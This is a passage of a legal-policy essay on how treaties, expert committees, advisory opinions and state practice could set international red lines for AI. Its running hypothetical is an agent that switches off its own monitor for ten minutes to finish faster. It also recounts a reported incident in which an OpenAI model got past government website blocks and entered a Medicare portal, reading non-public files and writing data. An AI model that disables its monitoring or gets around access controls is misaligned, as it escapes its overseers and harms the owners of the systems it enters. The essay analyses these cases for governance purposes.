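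The poisoning was illegal even though the schedules did not yet list Novichok agents. Under the general-purpose prohibition, a nerve agent intended for murder is a chemical weapon whether or not it is listed, and even a compound not yet invented would be covered. The schedules mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. In November 2019 the conference added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls, by adopting one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. Once the changes took effect in June 2020, governments had to declare any production of the listed agents and keep it within tight limits.

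The parties, including Russia, accepted the additions by consensus. Agreement was easier because Russia did not have to admit anything about Salisbury or give up a use it defended. A listing could also go through a simpler procedure than an amendment.

| Route under the Convention | What it can change | Support needed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The articles | A majority of all parties with no vote against, then ratification by those in favour | All parties |
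| Technical change | Administrative or technical matters in the annexes | No objection to the Executive Council's recommendation, or else a conference decision | All parties |
| Conference decision | Nothing in the text | Consensus, or two-thirds of those voting if consensus fails | Disputed |

### Clarification or amendment

The 2021 decision passed comfortably as a decision on a question about the Convention, but it would have failed as an amendment. A single vote against would have blocked it, and its 85 votes in favour fell short of the required majority of the 193 parties. A majority that cannot amend a treaty therefore has a good reason to call its proposal a clarification.

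New START's test, whether a change affects substantive rights or obligations, is not much help here, because any clarification worth voting on bars some party from doing something it thought was allowed. A better test is whether someone reading the existing text in good faith could have reached the same result without the vote. The 2021 decision under the Chemical Weapons Convention passes this test, at least for aerosols, because the Convention already required the type of chemical to suit the purpose.

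Russia's objection still has some merit, because the Convention's drafters explicitly restricted riot control agents and could have excluded opioids from law enforcement in the same way. But they also made every permitted purpose subject to the condition on types and quantities, and that condition would have little effect under Russia's reading.

It is harder to say whether the decision binds the ten states that opposed it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement about a treaty's meaning must be an agreement between the parties, and these parties did not agree. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice likewise held that resolutions the International Whaling Commission adopted without Japan's support were not an agreement on how to interpret the whaling convention.

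The majority could reply that every party accepted the conference's power when it joined. In 2021, OPCW members relied on a clause that lets the conference take decisions on any question related to the Convention. But that clause does not clearly let the conference fix the meaning of the text for everyone. Unlike the WTO's founders, the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not explicitly grant that power.

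The vote may matter less than it seems. If the majority read the Convention correctly, the text already bound Russia, and the decision is only evidence of what the text means. If the majority misread it, binding Russia required an amendment. Either way, the ten states that voted against the decision cannot expect the organisation to accept their reading. A majority can also impose consequences, as in April 2021, when it suspended Syria's voting rights over chemical attacks.

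### A technical commission for AI

An American and Chinese commission could settle many of the smaller questions about the overnight agent, such as how to time a gap in monitoring, which staff count as authorised, what the logs must contain, and whether a lapse in a sealed test environment counts. Under a lightly adapted version of the 1985 understanding on air defences, developers would not run an agent with outside access while its monitor was off. If an emergency forced them to, their government would have thirty days to explain.

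The commission would probably fail to settle whether automated monitoring can ever count as human control. The answer might cost one country's companies far more than the other's, and as with heavy missiles, officials are unlikely to agree later on a limit that the negotiators could not accept.

A commission for AI red lines would also struggle to establish the facts. American satellites could photograph the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but an AI agent that silences the system monitoring it may leave traces only in a company's logs. Each government would have to obtain those logs from its own developers before it could answer the other side's questions, and it might prefer not to investigate thoroughly.

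Drafters could model the red line itself on the chemical weapons treaty. They could ban any gap in people's ability to observe an agent unless the gap served a permitted purpose, such as maintenance, and its length and the agent's access were consistent with that purpose. Finishing a job faster would not be a permitted purpose, so the ten-minute gap would be a breach. A separate schedule could list known techniques that developers must always declare, such as letting an agent edit its monitor's settings. A new technique would be illegal even before anyone listed it, which would make the ban harder to design around than a sixty-second limit. The weak point would be the term "maintenance", which could cause the same trouble as "law enforcement".

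### Private talks and public results

Secrecy helped the Standing Consultative Commission. Graybeal testified that the two sides could discuss an ambiguous event without outsiders immediately concluding that someone had cheated. The Soviets could stop using a radar, and the Americans could shrink a shelter, without a public defeat.

Secrecy kept outsiders from knowing the rules. The official compliance report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted, described the SA-5 affair without mentioning the definition that the commissioners had initialled eight months earlier. The Agreed Statement was still classified in 1990. The CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission*, a secret record of a meeting at which the commissioners initialled dismantling procedures, became public only in 2004, about thirty years after the meeting.

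Secret definitions would do more damage in AI, because private companies build the systems. A developer in France or South Korea could not follow an American and Chinese reading of "human control" that it had never seen, and outside researchers could not check whether anyone complied. New START had a better arrangement: the commission's discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were public unless the two sides decided otherwise, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. An AI commission could go a little further and publish a short explanation with each agreement, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

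### The Council of Europe's conference

The Council of Europe's AI convention provides for its own conference, which does not exist yet. The convention had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Japan and Canada, by its second anniversary in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026.

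The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Three months must then pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

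Once the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI enters into force, article 23 will let its Conference of the Parties discuss problems, consider amendments, help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the treaty. These recommendations will not be binding, and an amendment will take effect only after every party has accepted it. The conference will therefore have less formal power than the chemical weapons conference, so governments will have less reason to fight interpretations they dislike.

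The conference will also have few red lines to interpret. The convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The conference could recommend that governments treat social scoring as such a use, but each would still decide for itself. The effect on companies would vary too, because Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors directly, while the EU will do so through its AI Act and Ukraine through other measures. A recommendation might therefore change the law in some countries and have no effect in others.

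## Expert committees and advisory opinions

Governments can also have independent experts or judges interpret a treaty. Many human rights treaties have a committee of independent experts that publishes its reading of the text, and some international courts answer legal questions even when there is no dispute to decide. Neither is normally binding, but judges and many governments treat both as good evidence of what the law is. An AI treaty could use either to settle what "human control" means before one government accuses another of allowing a breach.

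### How a committee writes a general comment

The UN Human Rights Committee has 18 members and monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with 175 parties. It issues documents called general comments to explain what the Covenant requires. One or two members, called rapporteurs, write a draft. The committee reviews it paragraph by paragraph, asks governments and others for comments, and then reviews a revised draft. It adopts the final text by consensus, according to LCNP, an American lawyers' group that works on nuclear disarmament.

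The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, on the right to life, already touches on AI. It replaced two comments from the 1980s, and its drafters wanted a sentence on new weapons. In the Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016), the rapporteur Yuval Shany reported that members had discussed the sentence at length without agreeing, so the rapporteurs had put it in square brackets. They had also added a reference to peacetime because, the week before, a robot in Dallas had delivered a bomb that killed a man who had murdered five police officers.

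The Dallas robot was not an autonomous weapon, because a police officer was steering it by remote control, but the final text still refers to peacetime. Schauer's warning about vivid cases evidently applies to committees too, though this addition was harmless and probably sensible.

In the text it adopted in 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee took the view that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" before establishing that their use is lawful. The committee did not explain what counts as judgment, or who has to establish lawfulness and how. Its wording puts the burden of proof on the government that wants the weapon, but it sets a condition rather than a red line, because a weapon that passed the legal test would be allowed. The committee also used milder language here than in the next paragraph, where it wrote that states "must",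 rather than "should", refrain from developing or using weapons of mass destruction.

A committee under an AI treaty could do something similar for the overnight agent. It might write that an agent that can switch off its monitor is not under human control unless the developer has shown that a person would notice at once. This would probably take a few years, but no government would have to ratify anything, and the committee could replace its text when agents changed.

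### Great weight, but no duty to follow

In 2010, the International Court of Justice explained how it treats such readings in the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. The judges wrote that the Court should "ascribe great weight to the interpretation adopted by this independent body", meaning the Human Rights Committee. Their reasons were that the Covenant's parties had set up the committee specifically to supervise the treaty, and that both individuals and governments need the law to be clear and consistent.

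The Court added that it was not obliged to follow the committee. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, it declined to follow a different committee, which had treated some discrimination based on current nationality as racial discrimination.

The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on how later practice affects treaties were more cautious. Under them, an expert committee's reading of a treaty is not itself state practice. It can prompt or describe such practice, but nobody should presume that a silent government accepts the reading. If an AI committee decided that human control requires a person to be watching, the silence of a hundred governments would not change the treaty's meaning.

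### A convention that never mentions strikes

Committees and governments disagreed for decades about a convention that never mentions strikes. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, in which governments, employers and workers all have votes, adopted Convention No. 87 in 1948. The convention protects freedom of association and lets workers' organisations organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes".

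The history in the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) begins in 1952, when an ILO committee called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights, without linking it to the convention. The Committee of Experts, an independent body that reviews governments' reports, then moved by small steps:

- In 1959 it saw a "possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention.
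- In 1973 it called a general ban a considerable restriction on what unions could do.
- By 1983 it found such a ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association.
- In 1992 it concluded that the right to organise activities includes strikes.

Over 33 years, these small steps together established a right that had been in doubt, and no government ratified any of them.

Employers' representatives had objected since 1989. Each year, a committee of governments, employers and workers picks serious violations of ILO conventions to discuss. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case about strikes, they and the workers could not agree on a list, and the committee examined no violations on any subject. In 2013 the employers argued that only the International Court of Justice had authority to interpret ILO conventions, and asked for a disclaimer in the experts' reports. The committee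 has left strikes out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87 ever since.

Ten years later the workers proposed asking the Court, the step that the employers' argument implied. The employers objected, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*, but on 10 November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body voted to send the question to the Court. The workers had originally proposed another question as well, on whether the Committee of Experts had authority to find a right to strike in the convention and to specify its limits, but the text that the Governing Body adopted did not include it.

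### The opinion of 21 May 2026

The Court advised, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. It began with the text, finding that the word "activities" is broad enough to include strikes, that nothing in the convention excludes them, and that they serve the convention's purpose of improving working conditions through freedom of association.

The Court then asked whether the parties' later practice had settled the matter. A significant majority of governments accepted the committees' reading, but the Court held that opposition from a number of others prevented a finding of agreement. It instead found a "common understanding" based on a second UN covenant of 1966, on economic and social rights, which expressly protects strikes. All but eight parties to Convention No. 87 have joined that covenant.

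This step is open to question. Four governments (Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland) had opposed this reading of the convention before the Court. The Court answered that Costa Rica and Switzerland had accepted the covenant's article on strikes without reservation, and that Japan and Bangladesh had not excluded the right as such. But a country can accept a right to strike under one treaty and still deny that another treaty contains it.

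The employers relied most on the drafting history, which the Court found inconclusive because governments in 1948 had mainly discussed strikes by public officials. The Court held that it could give the committees' readings "great weight", as in *Diallo*, but only as a supplementary means of interpretation. The readings confirmed a conclusion the Court had already reached, so the case doesn't show how much weight they would have if the text had supported the opposite conclusion.

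Several judges disagreed with this treatment of the committees. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) reports that Judge Bhandari preferred to give the committees' readings "due weight", depending on the expertise and consensus behind each one. Judge Tomka, who dissented, thought the Court had in effect answered a question the Governing Body had removed, about the experts' authority. Tomka has a point, since it is hard to give great weight to a body's interpretations without implying that it has the authority to interpret.

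The Court expressly declined to determine the content, scope or conditions of the right, so it did not decide whether civil servants or hospital staff may strike, or how much notice a union must give. It did describe a strike as a temporary stoppage or slowdown in support of demands or grievances, citing an ILO compilation of committee decisions. Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, points out that including slowdowns makes this description fairly broad. For everything else, unions and employers will have to go back to the committees, even though the original dispute was about the committees' authority.

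If a court were asked whether an AI treaty covers agents that disable their monitors, it might likewise answer yes without deciding about the ten minutes. That answer would still be useful if a committee could then work out the details. The treaty should therefore say explicitly that the committee may interpret it, and set a deadline for governments to object to each interpretation. At the ILO, 34 years passed between the employers' first objections and the referral to the Court.

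### Who may ask for an opinion

The UN General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question (International Court of Justice, 2024). The Assembly can also authorise other UN bodies and agencies to ask for opinions on legal questions within their own work. Individual governments and companies cannot ask for one.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons. It held that the WHO could deal with the weapons' health effects, but that their legality was outside the agency's work. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, might have the same problem if it asked whether a government must stop companies from building uncontrollable AI.

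When the requester is entitled to ask, the Court nearly always answers. It may decline for "compelling reasons", but it has never found any. Its predecessor refused a request in 1923 because the question concerned a dispute with Soviet Russia, which was outside the League of Nations and would not take part. The Court may also reword a question that is vague or misses the real issue. In the strike case, some participants wanted the Court to extend the question to the limits of the right to strike. The Court refused because the question was clear and the Governing Body had deliberately narrowed it.

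Advisory opinions are easier to request from other courts. Any single member of the Organization of American States can request one from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Argentina alone requested the Court's *Advisory Opinion 31 of 2025* (2025), on whether care is a human right, and the Court received 129 written briefs. A few small island states created an organisation by treaty in 2021 and gave it the power to request opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

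A treaty can also let its own conference request advisory opinions. The 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas lets its conference put certain questions to the law of the sea tribunal. The conference first meets on 11 January 2027, and *On a Matter or Involving It?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) already discusses what the conference may ask about the work of other organisations. An AI treaty that copied this clause would need an equally clear limit on what its conference could ask.

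### Nuclear weapons and the climate

The Court declined the WHO's request but on the same day answered the General Assembly, which had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The judges found no rule that specifically authorised these weapons and no comprehensive rule against them. They advised that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but could not conclude whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote decided it.

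The exception covers the situation in which a nuclear power would be most likely to use the weapons, so the opinion left the most important question open. This was partly because the phrase "in any circumstance" in the request made the judges consider the most extreme one. The Court also said it did not have enough information to judge some governments' argument that a small weapon used far from civilians could be lawful. Twenty-two years later, the Human Rights Committee went further in General Comment 36, finding any threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for the right to life. It could do so partly because its comments carry less weight than the Court's opinions.

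The three climate opinions were much more definite. In May 2024 the law of the sea tribunal found that greenhouse gases from human activity are marine pollution. According to E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ*, states must therefore use the best available science to limit emissions, including those of private companies. In 2025 a majority of the Inter-American Court declared a peremptory ban (one that permits no exceptions) on conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the common ecosystem.

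The International Court of Justice followed that July with a unanimous advisory opinion. It rejected some large emitters' argument that the climate treaties displaced general international law, which would have limited their duties mainly to what those treaties required. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that even countries outside the Paris Agreement can be responsible for failing to prevent significant harm. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) explains that the duties to prevent such harm and to cooperate apply to every state because they are customary law. Governments must meet a standard called due diligence, which generally means doing everything reasonably available to them, and the Court called this standard "stringent" for the climate.

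The three courts in the climate cases could draw on many related treaties and decades of scientific assessments that governments had approved. Even so, none of them calculated how far any particular country must cut its emissions.

| Opinion | Who asked | Months to answer | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1996 | UN General Assembly | 19 | Extreme self-defence |
| Climate, law of the sea tribunal, 2024 | Organisation of small island states | 17 | Each country's share of the cuts |
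| Climate, Inter-American Court, 2025 | Chile and Colombia | 30 | Each country's share of the cuts |
| Climate, International Court of Justice, 2025 | UN General Assembly | 28 | Each country's share of the cuts |
| Right to strike, 2026 | ILO Governing Body | 30 | Who may strike, and with what limits |

### A question about AI

As of early December 2026, no government or UN body appears to have asked the International Court of Justice or the Inter-American Court for an advisory opinion on AI. Autonomous weapons would be an obvious subject. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law applies to them, which leaves open how it applies. In August 2026, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross said that even arms manufacturers want clearer law, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

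A question on loss of control might read: "Must a state prevent advanced AI systems developed in its territory from causing significant harm to other states, and must it ensure that those systems remain under meaningful human control?"

The General Assembly could send a question about AI red lines to the International Court of Justice by majority vote, even if the countries with the largest AI companies objected. In 1994 it sent the Court a question about the legality of nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, against the opposition of most of the nuclear powers. The Court would almost certainly accept the AI question as a legal one, and would not reject it for being abstract.

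The answer to the first half of the question would probably be yes. The duty to prevent environmental harm grew out of the broader principle that a state should not let its territory be used to injure others. Lawyers are already applying the climate reasoning elsewhere, and McGill University's *With Due Diligence* applies it to activities in space. The Court also held that a government fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" of serious or irreversible harm. Völkerrechtsblog traces that passage to the law of the sea tribunal. Judges could apply the same test to AI without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

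In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a more ambitious argument, based on human rights, that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Under General Comment 36, governments must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and a threat can count even if no human directs it and nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues add the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible.

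The argument that governments have a duty to act on dangerous AI is weakest where it relies on the Human Rights Committee's endorsement of precaution, which appears in a paragraph about the environment and has to be extended to AI by analogy. The argument also relies on a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about rising seas to show that a threat may be ten or fifteen years away, but the committee found no violation of the right to life in that case. The form of regulation is deliberately left open, so even if the argument is right, governments would have a duty to do something about dangerous AI but no red line to enforce.

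The second half of the draft question would cause more trouble. The judges would have to interpret "meaningful human control" without an undisputed account of how often agents escape supervision. They might reply that states must exercise stringent due diligence in light of current science. That would be correct but wouldn't help the overnight agent's developer. Or they might find no specific rule requiring human control. Any government that opposed such a rule could then quote the Court, as nuclear powers can quote its finding that no comprehensive ban on their weapons exists.

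A clear but mistaken answer could be worse. If the judges said that a system is under human control as long as a person can shut it down, even an unmonitored agent with access to a power grid would qualify. Nobody can appeal an advisory opinion, so correcting this one would take a new treaty, a later case or another request. At the pace of recent opinions, a request made in January 2027 would be answered around the middle of 2029.

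It would be safer to ask the Court whether the general duty applies to AI and whether it requires a government to have dangerous systems assessed before release. The Court has required environmental impact assessments for projects that may cause significant harm across a border, so it could draw on those rulings. Experts could then decide what an assessment must cover, and revise those requirements without asking the Court for another opinion.

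### Law without consent

A state cannot normally be sued at the International Court of Justice unless it has agreed to the Court's jurisdiction. Critics object that advisory opinions get around this consent requirement, because a majority in the General Assembly can ask a question and the Court can then announce a duty under general law that applies even to governments that voted against asking. The United States made a version of this argument on 20 May 2026, when the Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution calling on states to meet the obligations in the climate opinion. According to IISD, the American delegate complained that the resolution treated non-binding conclusions as binding and called the Court's approach an overreach into state sovereignty.

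Defenders of the Court reply that its advisory opinions bind nobody. The Court advises the body that asked, and every UN member accepted this arrangement by joining. If a duty is customary, states created it through their own practice and the Court only identifies it. In the strike case, one participant argued that the judges would be settling a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The Court answered that the ILO's constitution provides for sending it such questions, and that years of negotiation had failed.

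This reply is convincing for the ILO, whose members had agreed to the procedure in advance. It is less convincing when the Court applies a very general duty in a new way. A government can ignore the opinion, but its own judges may cite it, and other governments will call its conduct illegal. The objection would be strongest for AI, where there is little state practice yet and judges would have to work out more of the rules themselves.

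An AI treaty could largely avoid the problem by letting its conference request opinions on the treaty's text, because every party would have consented to this by joining. The parties could also agree to be bound by the opinions. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities does this for certain disputes, which go to the Court for an opinion that both sides must accept as decisive. The parties would also have to decide how many of them must support a request. If consensus were required, a government whose companies were under suspicion could block the request, so a third of the parties would be a better threshold.

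## How incidents and state practice become law

A court deciding what general international law requires of AI would look at what governments have done and how they have explained it. Much of that evidence comes from unplanned incidents. An incident becomes law in roughly four steps: the facts become public, a government describes them in legal terms, other governments accept the description or protest, and officials and judges later cite it. Most incidents stop at the first or second step.

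### The burning of the *Caroline*

In December 1837, the American steamboat *Caroline* was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada, who were camped on an island in the Niagara River. A British force crossed to the New York side at night, seized the boat, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died.

The United States protested within days, and Britain called the raid self-defence. Neither government spelled out what self-defence required until New York arrested a Canadian for taking part and Britain demanded his release. In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The British envoy Lord Ashburton accepted this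 test in 1842, argued that the raid had met it, and regretted that Britain had not apologised at the time. Webster still disagreed about the facts but let the matter drop.

The two governments accepted Webster's definition but never agreed whether Britain had met it. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal quoted his words when it rejected the argument that Germany had invaded Norway in self-defence. Lawyers still apply the formula to attacks that have not yet happened, though they disagree about how much of it survived the UN Charter.

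### Fumes from Canada and a satellite overhead

A smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. Canada agreed in a 1935 convention to pay for the harm and to let three arbitrators decide what was still in dispute. They awarded $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 they held that no country may let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. They also required the smelter to record the weather with instruments and limit its emissions.

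The arbitrators had few international decisions to rely on, so they borrowed from US Supreme Court rulings on pollution between American states, as the convention allowed. Governments later repeated the principle without limiting it to fumes, including in the 1972 Stockholm Declaration on the environment. In 1996 the International Court of Justice treated this general version as established law.

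Passage through space became lawful after governments raised no objection to the first satellite. States have sovereignty over the air above their territory, and a foreign aircraft needs permission to cross it. The Soviet Union did not ask permission for Sputnik to pass over other countries in October 1957, and no government protested. The Eisenhower administration had a reason to keep quiet because it was planning spy satellites that would fly over the Soviet Union. The UN General Assembly declared space free for all states to use in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. In 1969 Manfred Lachs, a judge at the International Court of Justice, cited the lack of protest to explain how this freedom had become law so fast.

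Governments stayed silent only about overflight by satellites. When an American U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet Union in 1960, the Soviets shot it down and protested loudly. Governments still have not agreed on the height at which airspace ends.

### Three incidents that settled little

Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for the damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, in full settlement and without admitting liability.

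The Convention defines damage as death, injury or loss of property, and most of the debris had landed on empty land. Canada argued that radioactive land was damaged property. The Soviet Union never accepted this, so states still have not agreed whether cleaning up a danger before it hurts anyone counts as damage.

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, and for about three weeks a flood of internet traffic took down the websites of its government, banks and newspapers. Estonian ministers accused Russia of involvement and publicly questioned whether NATO's mutual defence clause applied, but Estonia never formally claimed to have suffered an armed attack. Russia denied responsibility and declined to help the investigation.

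Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers found in 2010, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Most analysts blame the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility. Iran admitted to some trouble with its centrifuges and made no formal legal claim.

Experts filled some of the gap in 2013 with the Tallinn Manual, which covers how international law applies to cyber operations. They wrote it at the invitation of a cyber defence centre that NATO countries had opened in Tallinn after the attacks there. They thought the Estonian attacks fell short of an armed conflict. They agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right of self-defence. The manual is influential, but it is not state practice.

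### What separates the two groups

| Event | Legal claim | The other side's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Caroline* | A general test for self-defence | Accepted the test, disputed the facts | Formula still in use |
| Trail smelter | Compensation for damage | Accepted liability and arbitration | Rule on cross-border harm |
| Sputnik | None | No protest | Free passage through space |
| Cosmos 954 | Compensation under a treaty | Paid half, admitted nothing | Clean-up costs unsettled |
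| Estonia | No formal claim | Denied involvement | Experts' opinion |
| Stuxnet | No formal claim | Did not acknowledge it | Experts' opinion |

In every case that produced law, a government openly accepted that the conduct was its own, or at least its responsibility. No government did so in the Estonia and Iran cases. Acceptance was not enough in the Cosmos 954 case, because the Soviet Union never said what it thought the law required. In the *Caroline* and smelter cases, one side also stated a general rule and the other responded to it. Neither side did this over Sputnik, but everyone could see the satellite and knew who had launched it.

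These cases are a biased sample. Lawyers remember the *Caroline* because it produced a formula, but they have forgotten thousands of border incidents that may have involved equally careful letters. The conditions are therefore worth testing on events outside the list.

When NATO openly bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, Britain and Belgium offered legal justifications, but Russia, China and India rejected them. Open conduct and a clear legal claim were not enough to create a rule when the reaction was so divided, and there is still no agreed right of humanitarian intervention. Governments can create a rule without a legal claim if they are willing to write it down. No government brought a claim against the Soviet Union for the fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but within five months of the accident governments had adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents.

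The governments' interests might explain both the legal talk and the outcome. Britain and the United States wanted to avoid a war in 1842, and both superpowers wanted satellites. But states with strong cyber forces had little reason to discuss the legality of Stuxnet. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of speaking in legal terms from the effect of wanting a rule.

An incident that has not produced a rule may still contribute to one later. The Nuremberg tribunal cited the *Caroline* case 104 years after Ashburton's letter, and someone comparing incidents in 1860 might have concluded that the case had produced no rule. Many governments have published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations since the Estonia and Stuxnet attacks, so those incidents may yet contribute to a rule.

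### When silence counts, and whose

A government that keeps quiet about an AI incident has not necessarily accepted it, although the example of Sputnik might suggest otherwise. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary international law, which the UN General Assembly took note of that year, a failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government can't react to an incident it doesn't know about, so secret AI practice is a weak basis for customary law, however consistent it is.

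In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that it could not attribute to states legal views they had not put forward themselves.

A government that wants to stay outside an emerging rule as a persistent objector must make its objection clear to other states and maintain it. In 1951 the International Court of Justice considered a supposed rule that a state could close off a bay only if the mouth was at most ten miles wide. The court said the rule could not have bound Norway in any case, because Norway had always opposed it. Persistent objectors are still bound by peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide. An American or Chinese government that wanted to avoid being bound by a custom on human control would have to say openly and repeatedly that it did not accept one, which might be embarrassing but would probably work.

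Some states' practice also matters more than others'. In 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the Court looked for extensive and nearly uniform practice that included the states whose interests were specially affected. A landlocked country's views on the seabed counted for less. For frontier AI, the obvious candidates for specially affected states are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and a rule that both opposed would be very hard to establish.

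According to the International Law Commission's commentary, "specially affected" does not mean powerful. A country whose hospitals or government systems are exposed to foreign agents is also specially affected, even if nobody there trains a large model. Two countries also cannot make general law by themselves. Their practice might create a custom between them, as the International Court of Justice accepted for Portugal and India in 1960, but it would not bind anyone else. It could become general law if other countries knew about the practice and did not object. Smaller countries that disagree with an American or Chinese reading of "human control" therefore have good reason to say so early.

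### Twenty middle powers

National laws also count as state practice, so a country can contribute to a custom without suffering an incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records what twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, had adopted or proposed by 30 July 2026. None of them hosts a frontier developer. For each jurisdiction, the paper records provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, as well as confirmed gaps.

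Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions dealt with how people use a system nearly four times as often as with what a system can do. Rules about social scoring or fake images are therefore much easier to find than rules about models that can copy themselves, help build a weapon or evade supervision. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

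Even the binding rules are weak evidence of custom. A government may ban something at home because voters dislike it, without believing that international law requires the ban. A gap in national law can't simply count as acceptance either, since parliament may not have addressed the subject yet. The mapping also deliberately excludes the United States and China, which build most of the AI systems. On the most severe capabilities, a court would therefore find little state practice in the countries exposed to them and would have to look to those two for the rest.

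Many incidents may not reach the first step. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's AI Act with California's law on frontier developers, which found that neither law imposes a duty to report near misses or provides a way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. Governments then depend on what developers choose to tell them.

### The breach of an Australian portal

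In June 2026 an OpenAI team asked an internal model to research medical spending. Australian government websites repeatedly blocked the model, but it got around one of the blocks and entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote data to the server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

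OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a model "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" without an account or password. The email called the problem a security vulnerability. Australia could not have protested for most of the summer because it did not know about the breach.

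Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September. He said the agent had gained unauthorised access and that his government was taking urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. He had complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The official review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set up under its *Terms of Reference*, called the breach an "AI-driven cyber incident".

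"Unauthorised access" is a term from computer crime. It fits a case against a company or a hacker but does not cover what one state owes another. Webster had addressed Britain, and the British government accused Russia of an unlawful use of force after the Salisbury poisoning, but Albanese's public complaints were about OpenAI. He said that humans must remain in control, but as a policy aim. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have described the breach as a violation of international law or as a loss of control in any legal sense.

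Australia would not have had a strong claim under the Trail Smelter rule. An American company's conduct does not automatically count as conduct of the United States, so Australia would have to argue that the US government failed to prevent the harm. The harm would also have to be of serious consequence, and Albanese called the direct effects minor because the agent seemed not to have taken any personal information. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force. This somewhat resembles Cosmos 954, since an apology of this kind ends a dispute without deciding the legal question.

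The November announcements mostly dealt with future incidents. The government accepted 18 recommendations from its review and plans a safety regulator and new legislation in 2027. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

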